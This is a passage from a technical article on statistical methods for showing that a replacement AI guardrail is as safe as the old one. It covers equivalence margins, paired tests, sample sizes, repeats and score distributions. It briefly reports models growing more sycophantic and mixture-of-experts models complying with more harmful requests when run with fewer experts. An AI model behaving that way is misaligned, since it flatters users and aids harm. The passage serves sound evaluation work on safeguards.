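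Map-reduce changed sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) by only 0.24 points, but it failed because its interval reached 2.07, just past the margin. ReAct had a slightly larger effect on the same benchmark, 0.28 points, but passed because its interval was narrower. Even if map-reduce had passed, a team could not have used the near-zero average to predict the effect on its own model, because Claude Opus 4.6 became less safe on this benchmark by 16.8 points while Llama 4 became safer by 18.8.

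*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided design. It studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes these models faster, but can also make them comply with more harmful requests. The paper proposes running the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, and fewer after that.

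Potraghloo and colleagues tested the fix on 889 harmful requests not used to design it, and specified the analysis before generating any answers. They would consider the faster model non-inferior if the upper end of Tango's 90% interval for the rise in harmful answers was below 3 points.

| Model | Rise with fewer experts (points) | Rise with the fix (points) | Non-inferior with the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
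| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 | Not shown |

DeepSeek's rise of 2.6 points is below the 3-point margin, but its interval extends above the margin. A team that compared only the estimate with the margin would have accepted DeepSeek. This one-sided paired test is probably the best template for a team replacing a guardrail, as long as the team adds a matching test on harmless prompts.

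### When nobody has labeled the prompts

Separating missed attacks from false blocks requires knowing which prompts are harmful. A team that samples last month's traffic usually doesn't know this, and labeling thousands of prompts by hand is expensive.

Regulators of medical tests have a similar problem. *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, by Biswas, explains that companies often seek US clearance for a new test by comparing it with one already on the market, and that the comparison may lack a reliable way to establish who is ill. The usual solution is to report two kinds of agreement with the older test. For guardrails, positive percent agreement is the share of prompts the old guardrail blocked that the new one also blocks. Negative percent agreement is the share of prompts the old guardrail allowed that the new one also allows.

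Take the earlier comparison with 2,000 prompts, in which *b* was 70 and *c* was 60, and suppose the old guardrail blocked 200 prompts:

| | New blocks | New allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old blocks | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Old allows | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |

Negative percent agreement is 97% (1,740/1,800), but positive percent agreement is only 65% (130/200). The new guardrail allows more than a third of the prompts the old one blocked, although the two have equivalent block rates. Overall agreement, at 93.5%, doesn't reveal this either, because most of the traffic is harmless and both guardrails allow it. Overall agreement depends more on these harmless prompts as attacks become rarer.

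Percent agreement treats the old guardrail as the standard, so a replacement that corrects the old one's mistakes scores lower. Swapping the guardrails' roles also changes the result from 65% to 68%, the share of the new guardrail's blocks that the old one also made (130/190). An unchanged guardrail wouldn't agree with itself 100% of the time if its verdicts vary between runs, so the team should run the old guardrail twice and use that agreement rate as the baseline.

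The team could also label only the 130 prompts on which the guardrails disagree. They would then know which guardrail misses more attacks in the sample, and how many more, because prompts with matching verdicts add equally to both totals. They still wouldn't know how accurate either guardrail is, since both may miss the same attacks. Medical researchers sometimes recheck only the disagreements and treat every agreement as correct, a practice called discrepant resolution. An appendix to FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* describes the problems this causes.

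### Choosing the margin

The calculations so far are easy once the team has a margin, but no calculation can determine what the margin should be. Schuirmann says that medical experts, not statisticians, should make that choice. A team can justify a margin for a guardrail in three main ways, each with a serious weakness.

The most direct way to choose a margin is to ask how much extra harm would be tolerable. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1% are harmful. A margin of 2 points then allows up to 200 more missed attacks and 19,800 more false blocks a day. Given these counts, a team might decide that 2 points is too loose for both kinds of error, or that it is fine for fraud but far too loose for weapons. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

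People disagree about how large a loss is tolerable, and a fixed margin in percentage points means different things for different guardrails. A loss of 2 points doubles the number of missed attacks if the old guardrail misses 2%, but raises it by only about 7% if the old guardrail misses 30%. A team could instead set the margin as a ratio, as drug researchers often do, and require that the new guardrail miss no more than 1.2 times as many attacks as the old one. This margin scales with the old guardrail's miss rate, but measuring the ratio precisely takes a very large test when misses are rare.

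Another approach is to base the margin on how much the original guardrail's results vary between runs. If rerunning it changes the result by 2 points, a 2-point change from a replacement seems acceptable too. Potraghloo and colleagues measured this variation by rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful answers never changed by more than 2.75 points, just inside their margin of 3.

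But this figure depends on the number of prompts. Each of those runs used 472, and chance differences between runs shrink as that number grows. With ten times as many prompts, the largest change would probably have been about 0.9 points. So a team could get a wider margin just by using a smaller test. The margin is also wider when the original guardrail is erratic, and if the original is perfectly repeatable, the margin is zero, which no replacement can meet. Rerunning the original is still worthwhile because it shows how much of an observed change could be noise, but it can't show how much harm is acceptable.

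The third approach comes from drug regulation and starts from how much a guardrail helps compared with having none. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers trials that compare a new drug with an existing one, usually because a placebo would be unethical or impractical. The guidance uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug is assumed to have in the trial, so a new drug that is worse than the existing one by less than M1 is still better than nothing. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and is normally smaller than M1. YHEC (2021), a British health economics consultancy, describes M2 as a share of the existing drug's effect that the new drug must preserve.

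Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 30% of attacks with no guardrail and 5% with the old one. M1 is then 25 points. A replacement that let the rate rise to 29% would be within M1 but would lose almost all of the benefit. If the team wants to keep 80% of the benefit, M2 is 5 points, which still allows the rate of harmful answers to double from 5% to 10%.

Drug companies also objected to M2. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and an industry association told the FDA that the definition of M2 was unclear and subjective, but the agency kept it. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in its comments on the draft that M1 should be enough, since a drug tested against a placebo only has to show some effect. That may be reasonable for approving a drug, but a team with a working guardrail can keep using it, so it has no reason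 to switch to a new one that is only shown to be better than no guardrail.

Guardrail teams have an advantage over drug companies because they can switch the guardrail off in a test environment and measure its benefit directly. In a trial without a placebo group, drug companies have to assume that the existing drug works as well as it did in earlier trials.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is meant to replace the agency's older guideline on choosing the margin. The draft was open for comment until 31 May 2026.

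AI regulation is vaguer than drug regulation on this point. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, allows companies a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher on benchmarks of the relevant risk, within a negligible margin of error. The code doesn't define how small a negligible margin is. A margin of error also differs from M because it measures noise rather than tolerable harm. If a company uses the interval from its own test as the margin of error, a smaller benchmark gives a wider interval, which makes the condition easier to meet. Schuirmann found a similar flaw in the old rule for drugs.

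Whichever approach a team takes, a margin chosen after seeing the results can turn almost any failure into a pass. Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they set their 3-point margin after the first two models had run, but before they tested the 889 new requests. In an earlier test of the fix, harmful answers rose by an average of 1.5 points, as scored by a second automated judge, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.8. That result is equivalent within 3 points but not within the 2 points that Gringras used.

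Small permitted losses can add up when a guardrail is replaced repeatedly. Sangfor's guardrail went through six versions after its launch. If each version could miss up to 2 percentage points more attacks than the one before, the last could miss 12 points more than the first while passing every test. The simplest protection is to keep the first version running in a test environment and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous version.

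## How many prompts and repeats a comparison needs

The team could have worked out in advance that the earlier comparison of 200 prompts could not have shown equivalence within 2 points. The calculation needs only the margin, M, and an estimate of the discordance, which is how often single runs of the two guardrails disagree. In this section, *d* is the discordance and δ is the true difference between the block rates.

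### One run per prompt

Each prompt scores +1 if only the old guardrail blocks it, −1 if only the new one does, and 0 if they agree. The observed difference in block rates is the average of these scores. If the true block rates are equal, the scores have a mean of zero, so their variance is the average of their squares, which is *d*, the rate at which the guardrails disagree. The standard error (SE) of the difference over *N* prompts is therefore √(d/N).

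For the guardrails to pass TOST, the observed difference has to be within M − 1.645 SE of zero. For 80% power, 80% of possible results must fall in that range, which leaves 10% above it and 10% below. In a normal distribution, 10% of results lie more than 1.282 standard errors above the mean. Setting M − 1.645 SE equal to 1.282 SE gives

$$N = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{M^2} \approx \frac{8.56\,d}{M^2}$$

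A non-inferiority test can fail in only one direction. All of the 20% chance of failure can then be on one side, and 0.842 replaces 1.282. For a discordance of 8%, the two tests need these numbers of prompts:

| Margin (points) | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,713 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 6,850 | 4,950 |
| 0.5 | 27,400 | 19,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts.

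It is easy to use the wrong multiplier. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) tabulates how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original, and uses 0.842 for the two-sided test. For a discordance of 12% and a margin of 2 points, it lists 1,855 questions as enough for 80% power if the true difference is zero. With that many questions, the model passes only if the observed difference is within 0.842 standard errors of zero, which happens 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 2,570 questions. An appendix justifies the 1.645 but not the 0.842.

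Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, splits the chance of failure between the two sides when the true difference is zero, which gives a z-value of 1.282. *Some theory on equivalence trials* derives the same rule. All of Singh's counts therefore need to rise by about 39%.

The correction also means that detecting a difference takes fewer questions than showing equivalence at the same margin, the opposite of Singh's conclusion. A two-sided difference test with 80% power needs (1.96 + 0.842)²d/M² questions. With Singh's figures that is about 2,350, which is more than the uncorrected 1,855 for equivalence but less than the corrected 2,570.

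### Estimating the discordance

Two tests of the same size can have very different precision. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of choosing which frames of a video to show a model. In one comparison, the model answered 18 of 200 questions correctly only with the first method and 17 only with the second. Although these counts are nearly equal, the discordance is 17.5%, so the test had 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 points. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would have required a margin of 8.7 points. Some other comparisons in the study had a discordance of only 2.5%, for which 200 questions would support a margin of 3.3 points.

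A team can estimate *d* from a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If the guardrails disagree on 16 of 200 prompts, the estimate is 8% and the 95% interval is about 5% to 13%. With that range, the team might need from 1,100 to 2,700 prompts for a 2-point margin.

Medical researchers can correct a poor estimate of the discordance while a trial is running. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes trials in which they re-estimate it partway through, keep the planned effect size, and adjust the number of patients without learning which treatment is ahead. A guardrail team could do this with software that reports only the number of disagreements, not which guardrail blocked each prompt.

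Teams that know only the two block rates can use the R function in statpsych's *Sample size for a paired-samples proportion equivalence test*. The function takes the correlation between the verdicts instead of *d*. If each guardrail blocks 10% of prompts and their verdicts are uncorrelated, *d* is 18% and a test with a 2-point margin needs about 3,850 prompts. With a correlation of 0.56, *d* falls to 8% and the test needs 1,713 prompts. The documentation recommends using the smallest plausible correlation, which gives the largest sample.

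### When the true difference is not zero

A new guardrail will rarely have exactly the same block rate as the old one. If the true difference is δ, the test has to distinguish δ from the nearer edge of the margin, and that distance is only M − |δ|. The chance of passing is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{M-\delta}{SE}-1.645\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{M+\delta}{SE}-1.645\right)-1$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. With a discordance of 8% and a margin of 2 points, 80% power requires:

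| True difference (points) | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,713 |
| 0.5 | 2,230 |
| 1 | 4,940 |
| 1.5 | 19,700 |
| 1.9 | 492,000 |

Once δ is a quarter of the margin or more, nearly all failures are on one side, and a simpler formula is accurate enough:

$$N \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{(M-|\delta|)^2}$$

If a team plans for a difference of zero and runs 1,713 prompts, but the true difference is 1 point, the test has only a 42% chance of passing, even though the new guardrail is well within the margin. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, warns that planning for zero when researchers expect a real difference is the most common reason equivalence trials fail.

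*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compared AI math tutors under six conditions, with 530 dialogues in each. All 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent within 10 points, but only three were equivalent within 5. One of the other pairs differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval of −2.0 to 6.2. If 2.1 points is the true difference, showing equivalence within 5 would take about 2,400 dialogues per condition.

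### More prompts or more repeats

A team that runs out of prompts may try running each one several times. Whether this helps depends on why the guardrails disagree.

Suppose each guardrail runs *r* times on every prompt and the team averages the verdicts. On one prompt, the difference between the two averages varies around the per-prompt difference, D(x), because of chance in the runs. Its variance is [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/r. D(x) also varies from prompt to prompt. Adding the two sources gives the variance of the overall difference:

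$$\frac{\text{Var}\,D(X) + E[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]/r}{N}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of language model test scores in the same way. Write V for Var D(X), the part due to real differences between prompts, and W for the expected value in the second term, which is the average of the two guardrails' self-disagreement rates. With one run per prompt and equal block rates, V + W equals *d*. Repeats divide W by *r* but don't affect V, so the sample-size formula for equivalence becomes

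$$N = \frac{8.56\,(V+W/r)}{M^2}$$

With a discordance of 8% and a 2-point margin, one run per prompt always takes 1,713 prompts, but the requirement for five runs depends on V and W:

| Cause of the disagreements | Prompts with five runs each | Runs of each guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance in the runs | 343 | 1,715 |
| Half chance, half real differences | 1,028 | 5,140 |
| Only real differences | 1,713 | 8,565 |

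In the first row, where the two guardrails are identical, running 343 prompts five times each takes about as many calls as running 1,713 prompts once. In the other rows, designs with repeats need more calls for the same precision. The total number of calls is proportional to rV + W, so repeats can never reduce it.

They can still save money if prompts are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the cheapest number of runs per problem for testing one model. For two guardrails, if each labeled prompt costs *c* and one run of both guardrails costs *g*, the rule becomes

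$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{W\,c}{V\,g}}$$

Suppose V and W are equal, a label costs $1, and a pair of runs costs 1 cent. The best choice is then ten pairs of runs per prompt, for which the team needs 943 prompts and spends about $1,040. With one pair per prompt, it would need 1,713 prompts and spend $1,730.

Two studies of language models seem to disagree about how much repeats help. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found much larger gains. On 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when analyzed separately, and by 8 points in a paired analysis. Averaging many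 runs in the paired analysis reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured the precision of one model's score, while Wang measured the difference between two models. Comparing models on the same problems largely cancels the effect of problem difficulty, but not the randomness of each run.

A guardrail comparison is also paired, but pairing doesn't guarantee gains as large as Wang's. The reasoning guardrails described earlier gave different verdicts when rerun for about 2.5% of prompts. If the same is true of both the old and new guardrails, and their discordance is 8%, W is 2.5% and V is 5.5%. Five runs per prompt would then reduce the requirement from 1,713 prompts to 1,285, but each guardrail would need 6,425 runs. Repeats would help more if the team were moving an erratic guardrail to another server without changing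 the model.

The team needs at least two runs on some prompts to estimate V and W, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. The team should average the verdicts on each prompt before calculating a standard error. In the half-and-half case above, treating the 5,140 pairs of runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.39 points instead of the correct 0.68. But if the team cares only about a fixed list of prompts, such as attacks that have already caused trouble, the variance no longer includes V, because the result doesn't need to apply to other prompts.

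If a guardrail returns its scores, repeats may be unnecessary. For a guardrail that draws a one-word verdict at temperature 1, the score is the verdict probability, so one call gives that probability without sampling noise. Miller recommends using such probabilities when a test doesn't involve reasoning.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, the chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. A single answer then has a variance of 1/4, and repeats can remove up to two-thirds of it. At temperature zero, the variance is still 1/4, but it comes entirely from differences between questions, so repeats can't remove any of it.

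### A test with only 198 questions

Sometimes the number of prompts is fixed. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested whether different ways of measuring a language model's confidence agree, using the 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, coded as 0 or 1. A guardrail that gives a harmful prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful has a Brier score of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.16.

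The study registered a margin of 0.015 in advance and compared three pairs of measurement conditions. All three results were inconclusive. For the pair that differed in temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero, which is evidence of a difference, but the data couldn't establish whether the difference was smaller than the margin.

By a rough calculation, 198 questions may be too few. Even if the true average difference in Brier score is zero, that many questions give an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the standard deviation of the differences is no more than 0.072. But changing one score from 0.9 to 0.6 on a harmful prompt changes its Brier score by 0.15. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the study would have needed about 1,520 questions for the same chance.

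The same study did show equivalence in another comparison, which tested whether a measure of calibration error changes when a service reveals only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The measure changed by at most 0.00006, and the equivalence margin was 0.02.

More repeats could have made the inconclusive comparisons more sensitive, but only up to a limit set by the number of prompts. In Miller's example with two models and 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The correlation of 0.5 assumed in the example gives 12.9 and 6.8.) Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.7 points, because 198 questions are a small sample of all the questions someone could ask.

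### Rare blocks and single prompts

On ordinary traffic, a guardrail may block very few prompts. Suppose the old and new guardrails each block 0.2% of requests, and half of each one's blocks are requests that the other allows. The discordance is then 0.2%. For a 2-point margin, the formula gives a sample size of only 43 prompts, but the result would be worthless because a replacement that blocked nothing would lower the block rate by 0.2 points, well within the margin.

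The margin has to be small compared with the block rate. *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies* makes a related point about drug trials, where a fixed margin of 5 percentage points corresponds to a different ratio at each response rate. If the team sets M at 0.05 points, a quarter of the block rate, it needs about 68,500 prompts and should expect about 137 disagreements. A test of 1,713 prompts with a discordance of 8% and a margin of 2 points has the same expected number of disagreements, because that number depends only on the ratio of discordance to margin, which is four in both cases.

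The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it is unreliable when it predicts few disagreements. Nam (1997), in *Establishing Equivalence of 2 Treatments and Sample-Size Requirements in Matched-Pairs Design*, found that an earlier test based on a similar approximation produced too many false positives. *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* recommends at least 120 pairs even with a margin of 15 points. A team that expects few disagreements should simulate the planned test, or use the rule of three if it expects none.

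Studying a single prompt closely also takes many runs. Suppose the old guardrail blocks the question about picking a shed lock half the time, and the new one blocks it 60% of the time. A two-proportion test needs about 390 runs of each guardrail to detect this difference with 80% power. Doing the same for 1,000 prompts would take 780,000 calls. Showing equivalence within 10 percentage points on one prompt takes slightly more runs, about 430 of each guardrail if both block it half the time.

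### Near-duplicate prompts

Attack collections often contain many versions of the same trick. If a new guardrail misses one version, it may miss the others too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. For families of *m* similar prompts, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the differences in verdict on two prompts from the same family. With ten versions of each attack and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The team then needs about 6,340 prompts from 634 families instead of 1,713 unrelated prompts. If it has 1,713 prompts from 171 families, they give about as much precision as 463 unrelated ones.

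Repeats are the extreme case of near-duplicates. Runs on the same prompt form a family with correlation V/(V + W), and substituting this into the design effect gives the earlier formula for repeats.

Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model's score, accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The effect may be smaller when comparing two guardrails, since a family of prompts that is hard for both adds little to the difference between them. But it can be large if the replacement consistently misses a particular trick.

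To account for families after the test, the team adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{families}}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{family}} (y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

In this formula, *y*ᵢ is the difference in verdict on prompt *i*, and ȳ is its average over all prompts. If ten versions of an attack, which form one family, all change in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error rises. The families have to be independent of one another, and there must be a reasonable number of them, so a thousand rewordings of five attacks count as only five families.

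### Ten categories that must all pass

If a team runs ten independent equivalence tests with 80% power each, one per harm category, a replacement with no true difference in any category has only an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰).

For an 80% chance of passing all ten category tests, each test needs 97.8% power, which raises the multiplier from 1.282 to 2.29. With 8% discordance and a 2-point margin, each category then needs about 3,100 prompts, or about 31,000 in total. If the team needs only non-inferiority, the total is about 26,800.

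The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when a replacement must pass one non-inferiority test on harmful prompts and another on harmless ones. If each test has 80% power, an equally good replacement passes both only 64% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,680 prompts of each kind instead of 1,240.

A team that can't do this could set wider margins for less serious categories, or require a pass only for the most dangerous categories and report confidence intervals for the rest. The team has to make that choice, like the choice of margin, before seeing the results.

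### Borderline prompts

Most traffic is plainly harmless, and both guardrails allow it every time. A team may therefore prefer to test prompts that the old guardrail scores close to the threshold, where a change is more likely to alter the verdict.

Testing only borderline prompts is a good idea for a difference test. Suppose 10% of prompts are borderline, and the replacement's block rate is 10 percentage points lower on those and unchanged on the rest, so it is 1 point lower overall. If the two guardrails disagree on 44% of borderline prompts and 4% of the others, they disagree on 8% overall. McNemar's test then needs about 6,300 randomly chosen prompts to detect the drop with 80% power, but only about 350 if they are all borderline. Using borderline prompts doesn't cause extra false alarms if the team selects them before comparing the guardrails, because two identical guardrails behave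 the same on borderline prompts too.

For an equivalence test, however, the average over such a sample is misleading. Suppose the team uses 350 borderline prompts and 950 others. The expected drop in this sample is 2.7 points, which is outside a 2-point margin, although the drop in traffic is only 1 point. The remedy is to calculate the difference in each group and weight it by that group's share of the traffic:

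$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1 \text{ point}$$

The variance of the weighted difference is the sum of the squared weights times each group's variance, divided by its number of prompts. If the true difference is zero in both groups, those variances are 0.44 and 0.04, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2 \times 0.44}{350}+\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.04}{950}} = 0.68 \text{ points}$$

This sample of 1,300 prompts gives the same precision as 1,713 randomly chosen prompts. The split into 350 and 950 follows the best allocation, which makes the number of prompts in each group proportional to the group's weight times its standard deviation.

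Adding more borderline prompts makes the estimate less precise. With 1,170 borderline prompts and 130 others, the standard error rises to 1.59 points, about twice that of a random sample of 1,300, because the 130 have to represent 90% of the traffic. If the team leaves the other prompts out entirely, no weighting can correct the estimate. The new guardrail may be borderline on some of them, including prompts that the old one always blocked or always allowed.

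## Equivalence of whole verdict and score distributions

An equivalence test on block rates accepts guardrail B, which never blocks 100 of the 1,000 attacks, as a replacement for A, which blocks each attack 90% of the time. To rule this out, a team can set the margin on the average squared per-prompt difference. The null hypothesis is then

$$E[D(X)^2] \ge M^2$$

Squaring the margin lets us state M in percentage points. If M is 10 points, the average squared difference must be below 0.01, which is the value for two guardrails that differ by exactly 10 points on every prompt. The average for A and B is 0.09, so they should fail the equivalence test.

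The two-run estimator, which multiplies two separate differences between the guardrails' verdicts, gives an unbiased estimate of this average. The team also needs an upper confidence bound, which it can get by resampling:

1. Run each guardrail twice on each of *N* prompts and calculate the average product.
2. Draw *N* prompts at random from those tested, allowing the same prompt to come up more than once. Keep each prompt's four verdicts together.
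3. Calculate the average product for this new set, and repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Take the value that 95% of these averages fall below. Declare equivalence if it is less than M².

If the prompts include families of near-duplicates, the team should draw whole families instead.

With 1,000 prompts, the bound for A and B is about 0.105, far above 0.01. For A and a perfect copy of A, it is typically 0.009, so the copy passes slightly more than half the time. Giving the copy an 80% chance of passing takes about 2,000 prompts. Halving the margin M to 5 points raises this to 32,000, because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of M, rather than to its square as for block rates.

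Repeats therefore help much more here than in a test of block rates, where they never reduce the total number of calls. With ten runs of each guardrail per prompt and every pair of runs in the estimate, testing at the 5-point margin takes about 680 prompts, or 6,800 runs of each guardrail instead of 64,000. The saving is this large only if the guardrails are nearly identical, since repeats don't reduce the variation from real differences between prompts.

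If every product is zero, resampling fails because every new set also averages zero, even if the team tested only ten prompts. The rule of three still gives a valid upper bound of 3/N on the average squared difference, because that average can't exceed the chance that a product is 1.

Two replacements that both pass an equivalence test against the same old guardrail may not be equivalent to each other. If each differs from the old guardrail by 10 points on every prompt, but in opposite directions, they differ from each other by 20 points and their average squared difference is 0.04. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, called "biocreep", in generic drugs.

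### Large differences on a few prompts

An average of 0.01 could also come from ten prompts in 1,000 that the old guardrail always blocked and the new one never blocks, and an attacker would need only one of those prompts.

The bound on the average squared difference still limits how many prompts can have large differences. The share of prompts on which the guardrails differ by at least *t* is at most the average divided by *t*². If the average is below 0.01, fewer than 1% of prompts can have reversed completely, and fewer than 4% can have changed by 50 percentage points or more.

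Finding those prompts takes more runs. When the team compares A with its copy, about 16 of the 1,000 products equal 1 by chance. Ten reversed prompts would also have products of 1, and the team couldn't tell them from the chance results using only the four verdicts on each prompt. The team could run all of these prompts another ten times, which takes little compute. But this would find only prompts whose product was 1 the first time. If A always blocks a prompt and the new guardrail blocks it half the time, the product is 1 only a quarter of the time.

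With very few runs per prompt, even an unlimited number of prompts may not show whether the differences between two guardrails are small and widespread or large and rare. Suppose an old guardrail blocks every prompt in a borderline set half the time. One replacement blocks half of these prompts 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Another matches the old guardrail on 96% of the prompts, but always blocks 2% and never blocks the remaining 2%. For both replacements, the average squared difference in blocking probability from the old guardrail is 0.01.

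With two runs per prompt, both replacements block twice on 26% of prompts, once on 48% and never on 26%. With three runs, both still have the same distribution of block counts. With four runs, the distributions differ slightly. The first replacement blocks exactly twice on 34.6% of prompts and the second on 36.0%, and the team would need about 8,600 prompts to detect the difference from these percentages. With ten runs, the first gives the same verdict every time on 0.6% of prompts and the second on 4.2%, so a few hundred prompts are enough to detect the difference.

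A team that worries about single prompts should therefore concentrate its repeats on the most dangerous ones, where one reversal would matter.

### Margins on scores

If the guardrails return scores, the team can set a margin on the distance between the two score distributions. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) gives a resampling test for data that fall into a fixed number of categories, and it works with many distance measures. The team can apply it to scores after rounding them, for example to two decimal places. The margin's meaning for users depends on which distance measure the team chooses.

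If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two guardrails' score distributions is below a 5-point margin, their block rates differ by less than 5 points at any shared threshold, even one the team chooses after the test.

This guarantee takes more data than a test at one threshold, because the largest measured gap is positive even when the guardrails are identical. With 1,000 scores from each guardrail on separate random prompts, chance alone produces a largest gap of 3.9 points on average.

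*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* deals with a similar problem for the maximum mean discrepancy. One of its tests relies on a normal approximation and can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. The other uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the true distance is at most the observed distance plus the sampling error, and estimates how large that error could be by resampling. This second test controls false findings of equivalence better but has less power.

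The same reasoning works for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The team needs about 4,700 scores from each guardrail for an 80% chance of showing that two identical guardrails are within 5 points at every threshold. A test at one threshold needs at most 1,700 from each.

The paper also proposes choosing the margin from the data, as the smallest difference for which the test reaches a given power. A guardrail team shouldn't do this, because a test with fewer samples would again get a wider margin.

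The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For scores between 0 and 1, it also equals the gap in block rates averaged over all thresholds. This average can be small even when the gap is large at the threshold the team uses. If every score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02, but the block rate at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 100% to zero.

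A Wasserstein margin is still informative about the block rate if few scores are near the threshold. If the distance is 0.002, the old and new scores can be paired so that they differ by 0.002 on average, so at most 2% of pairs differ by more than 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the block rate can therefore fall by at most 2 percentage points plus the share of old scores between 0.5 and 0.6. That share is usually small when the guardrail reasons before scoring.

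Drug regulators use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) describes using it to compare medicines whose particle size distribution has several peaks. The company averages the size profiles of the original product's samples, then measures how far each original and generic sample is from that average. If the generic samples are about as far away as the original ones, the products have equivalent profiles.

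This sensibly accounts for the original's own variation, but it compares only the samples' distances from the average, not their directions. Original samples might scatter in all directions around the average while every generic sample deviates in the same direction by the same amount. The distances would then match even though the generic is consistently different.

With any of these distances, the team has to compare scores prompt by prompt, because pooling them hides the difference between A and B. Half the energy distance on one prompt is the squared difference between the guardrails' verdict probabilities, averaged over all thresholds. The team can estimate this without bias from two runs of each guardrail on each prompt, then average the estimates over prompts and apply the resampling procedure described above. This is probably the best choice for most teams, though it requires access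 to scores.

### Why close is harder to show than equal

Some guardrails also return a category of harm or a written rationale, so the number of possible outcomes of a run, *k*, can be large. The L1 distance between two guardrails on a prompt is the absolute difference in each outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. It is twice the total variation distance, so for a plain verdict it is 2|D(x)|.

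Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many samples it takes to distinguish equal distributions from ones at least ε apart. Up to a constant factor, the number is

$$\max\left\{\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

This gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and no method can do so with substantially fewer samples. Estimating every probability separately would take about k/ε² samples, which is far more when *k* is large.

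The saving comes from a statistic that needs no accurate estimate of any single probability. If outcome *i* occurs *X*ᵢ times in one sample and *Y*ᵢ times in the other, it is

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(X_i-Y_i)^2}{X_i+Y_i} - 1\right]$$

The sum covers every outcome that occurs at least once. Suppose one of them is equally likely under both guardrails and occurs ten times in total. Each occurrence is then equally likely to be in either sample, independently of the others, so the squared difference between the two counts averages ten. Dividing by the total and subtracting 1 gives a term that averages zero, so the whole statistic averages zero if the distributions are equal.

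A test like this can't establish equivalence, because it guarantees nothing about distributions that are close but not equal, such as those of two guardrails with slightly different weights. An equivalence test has to accept distributions that are within a small distance ε₁ of each other and reject those at least ε₂ apart. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that this takes at most a constant times

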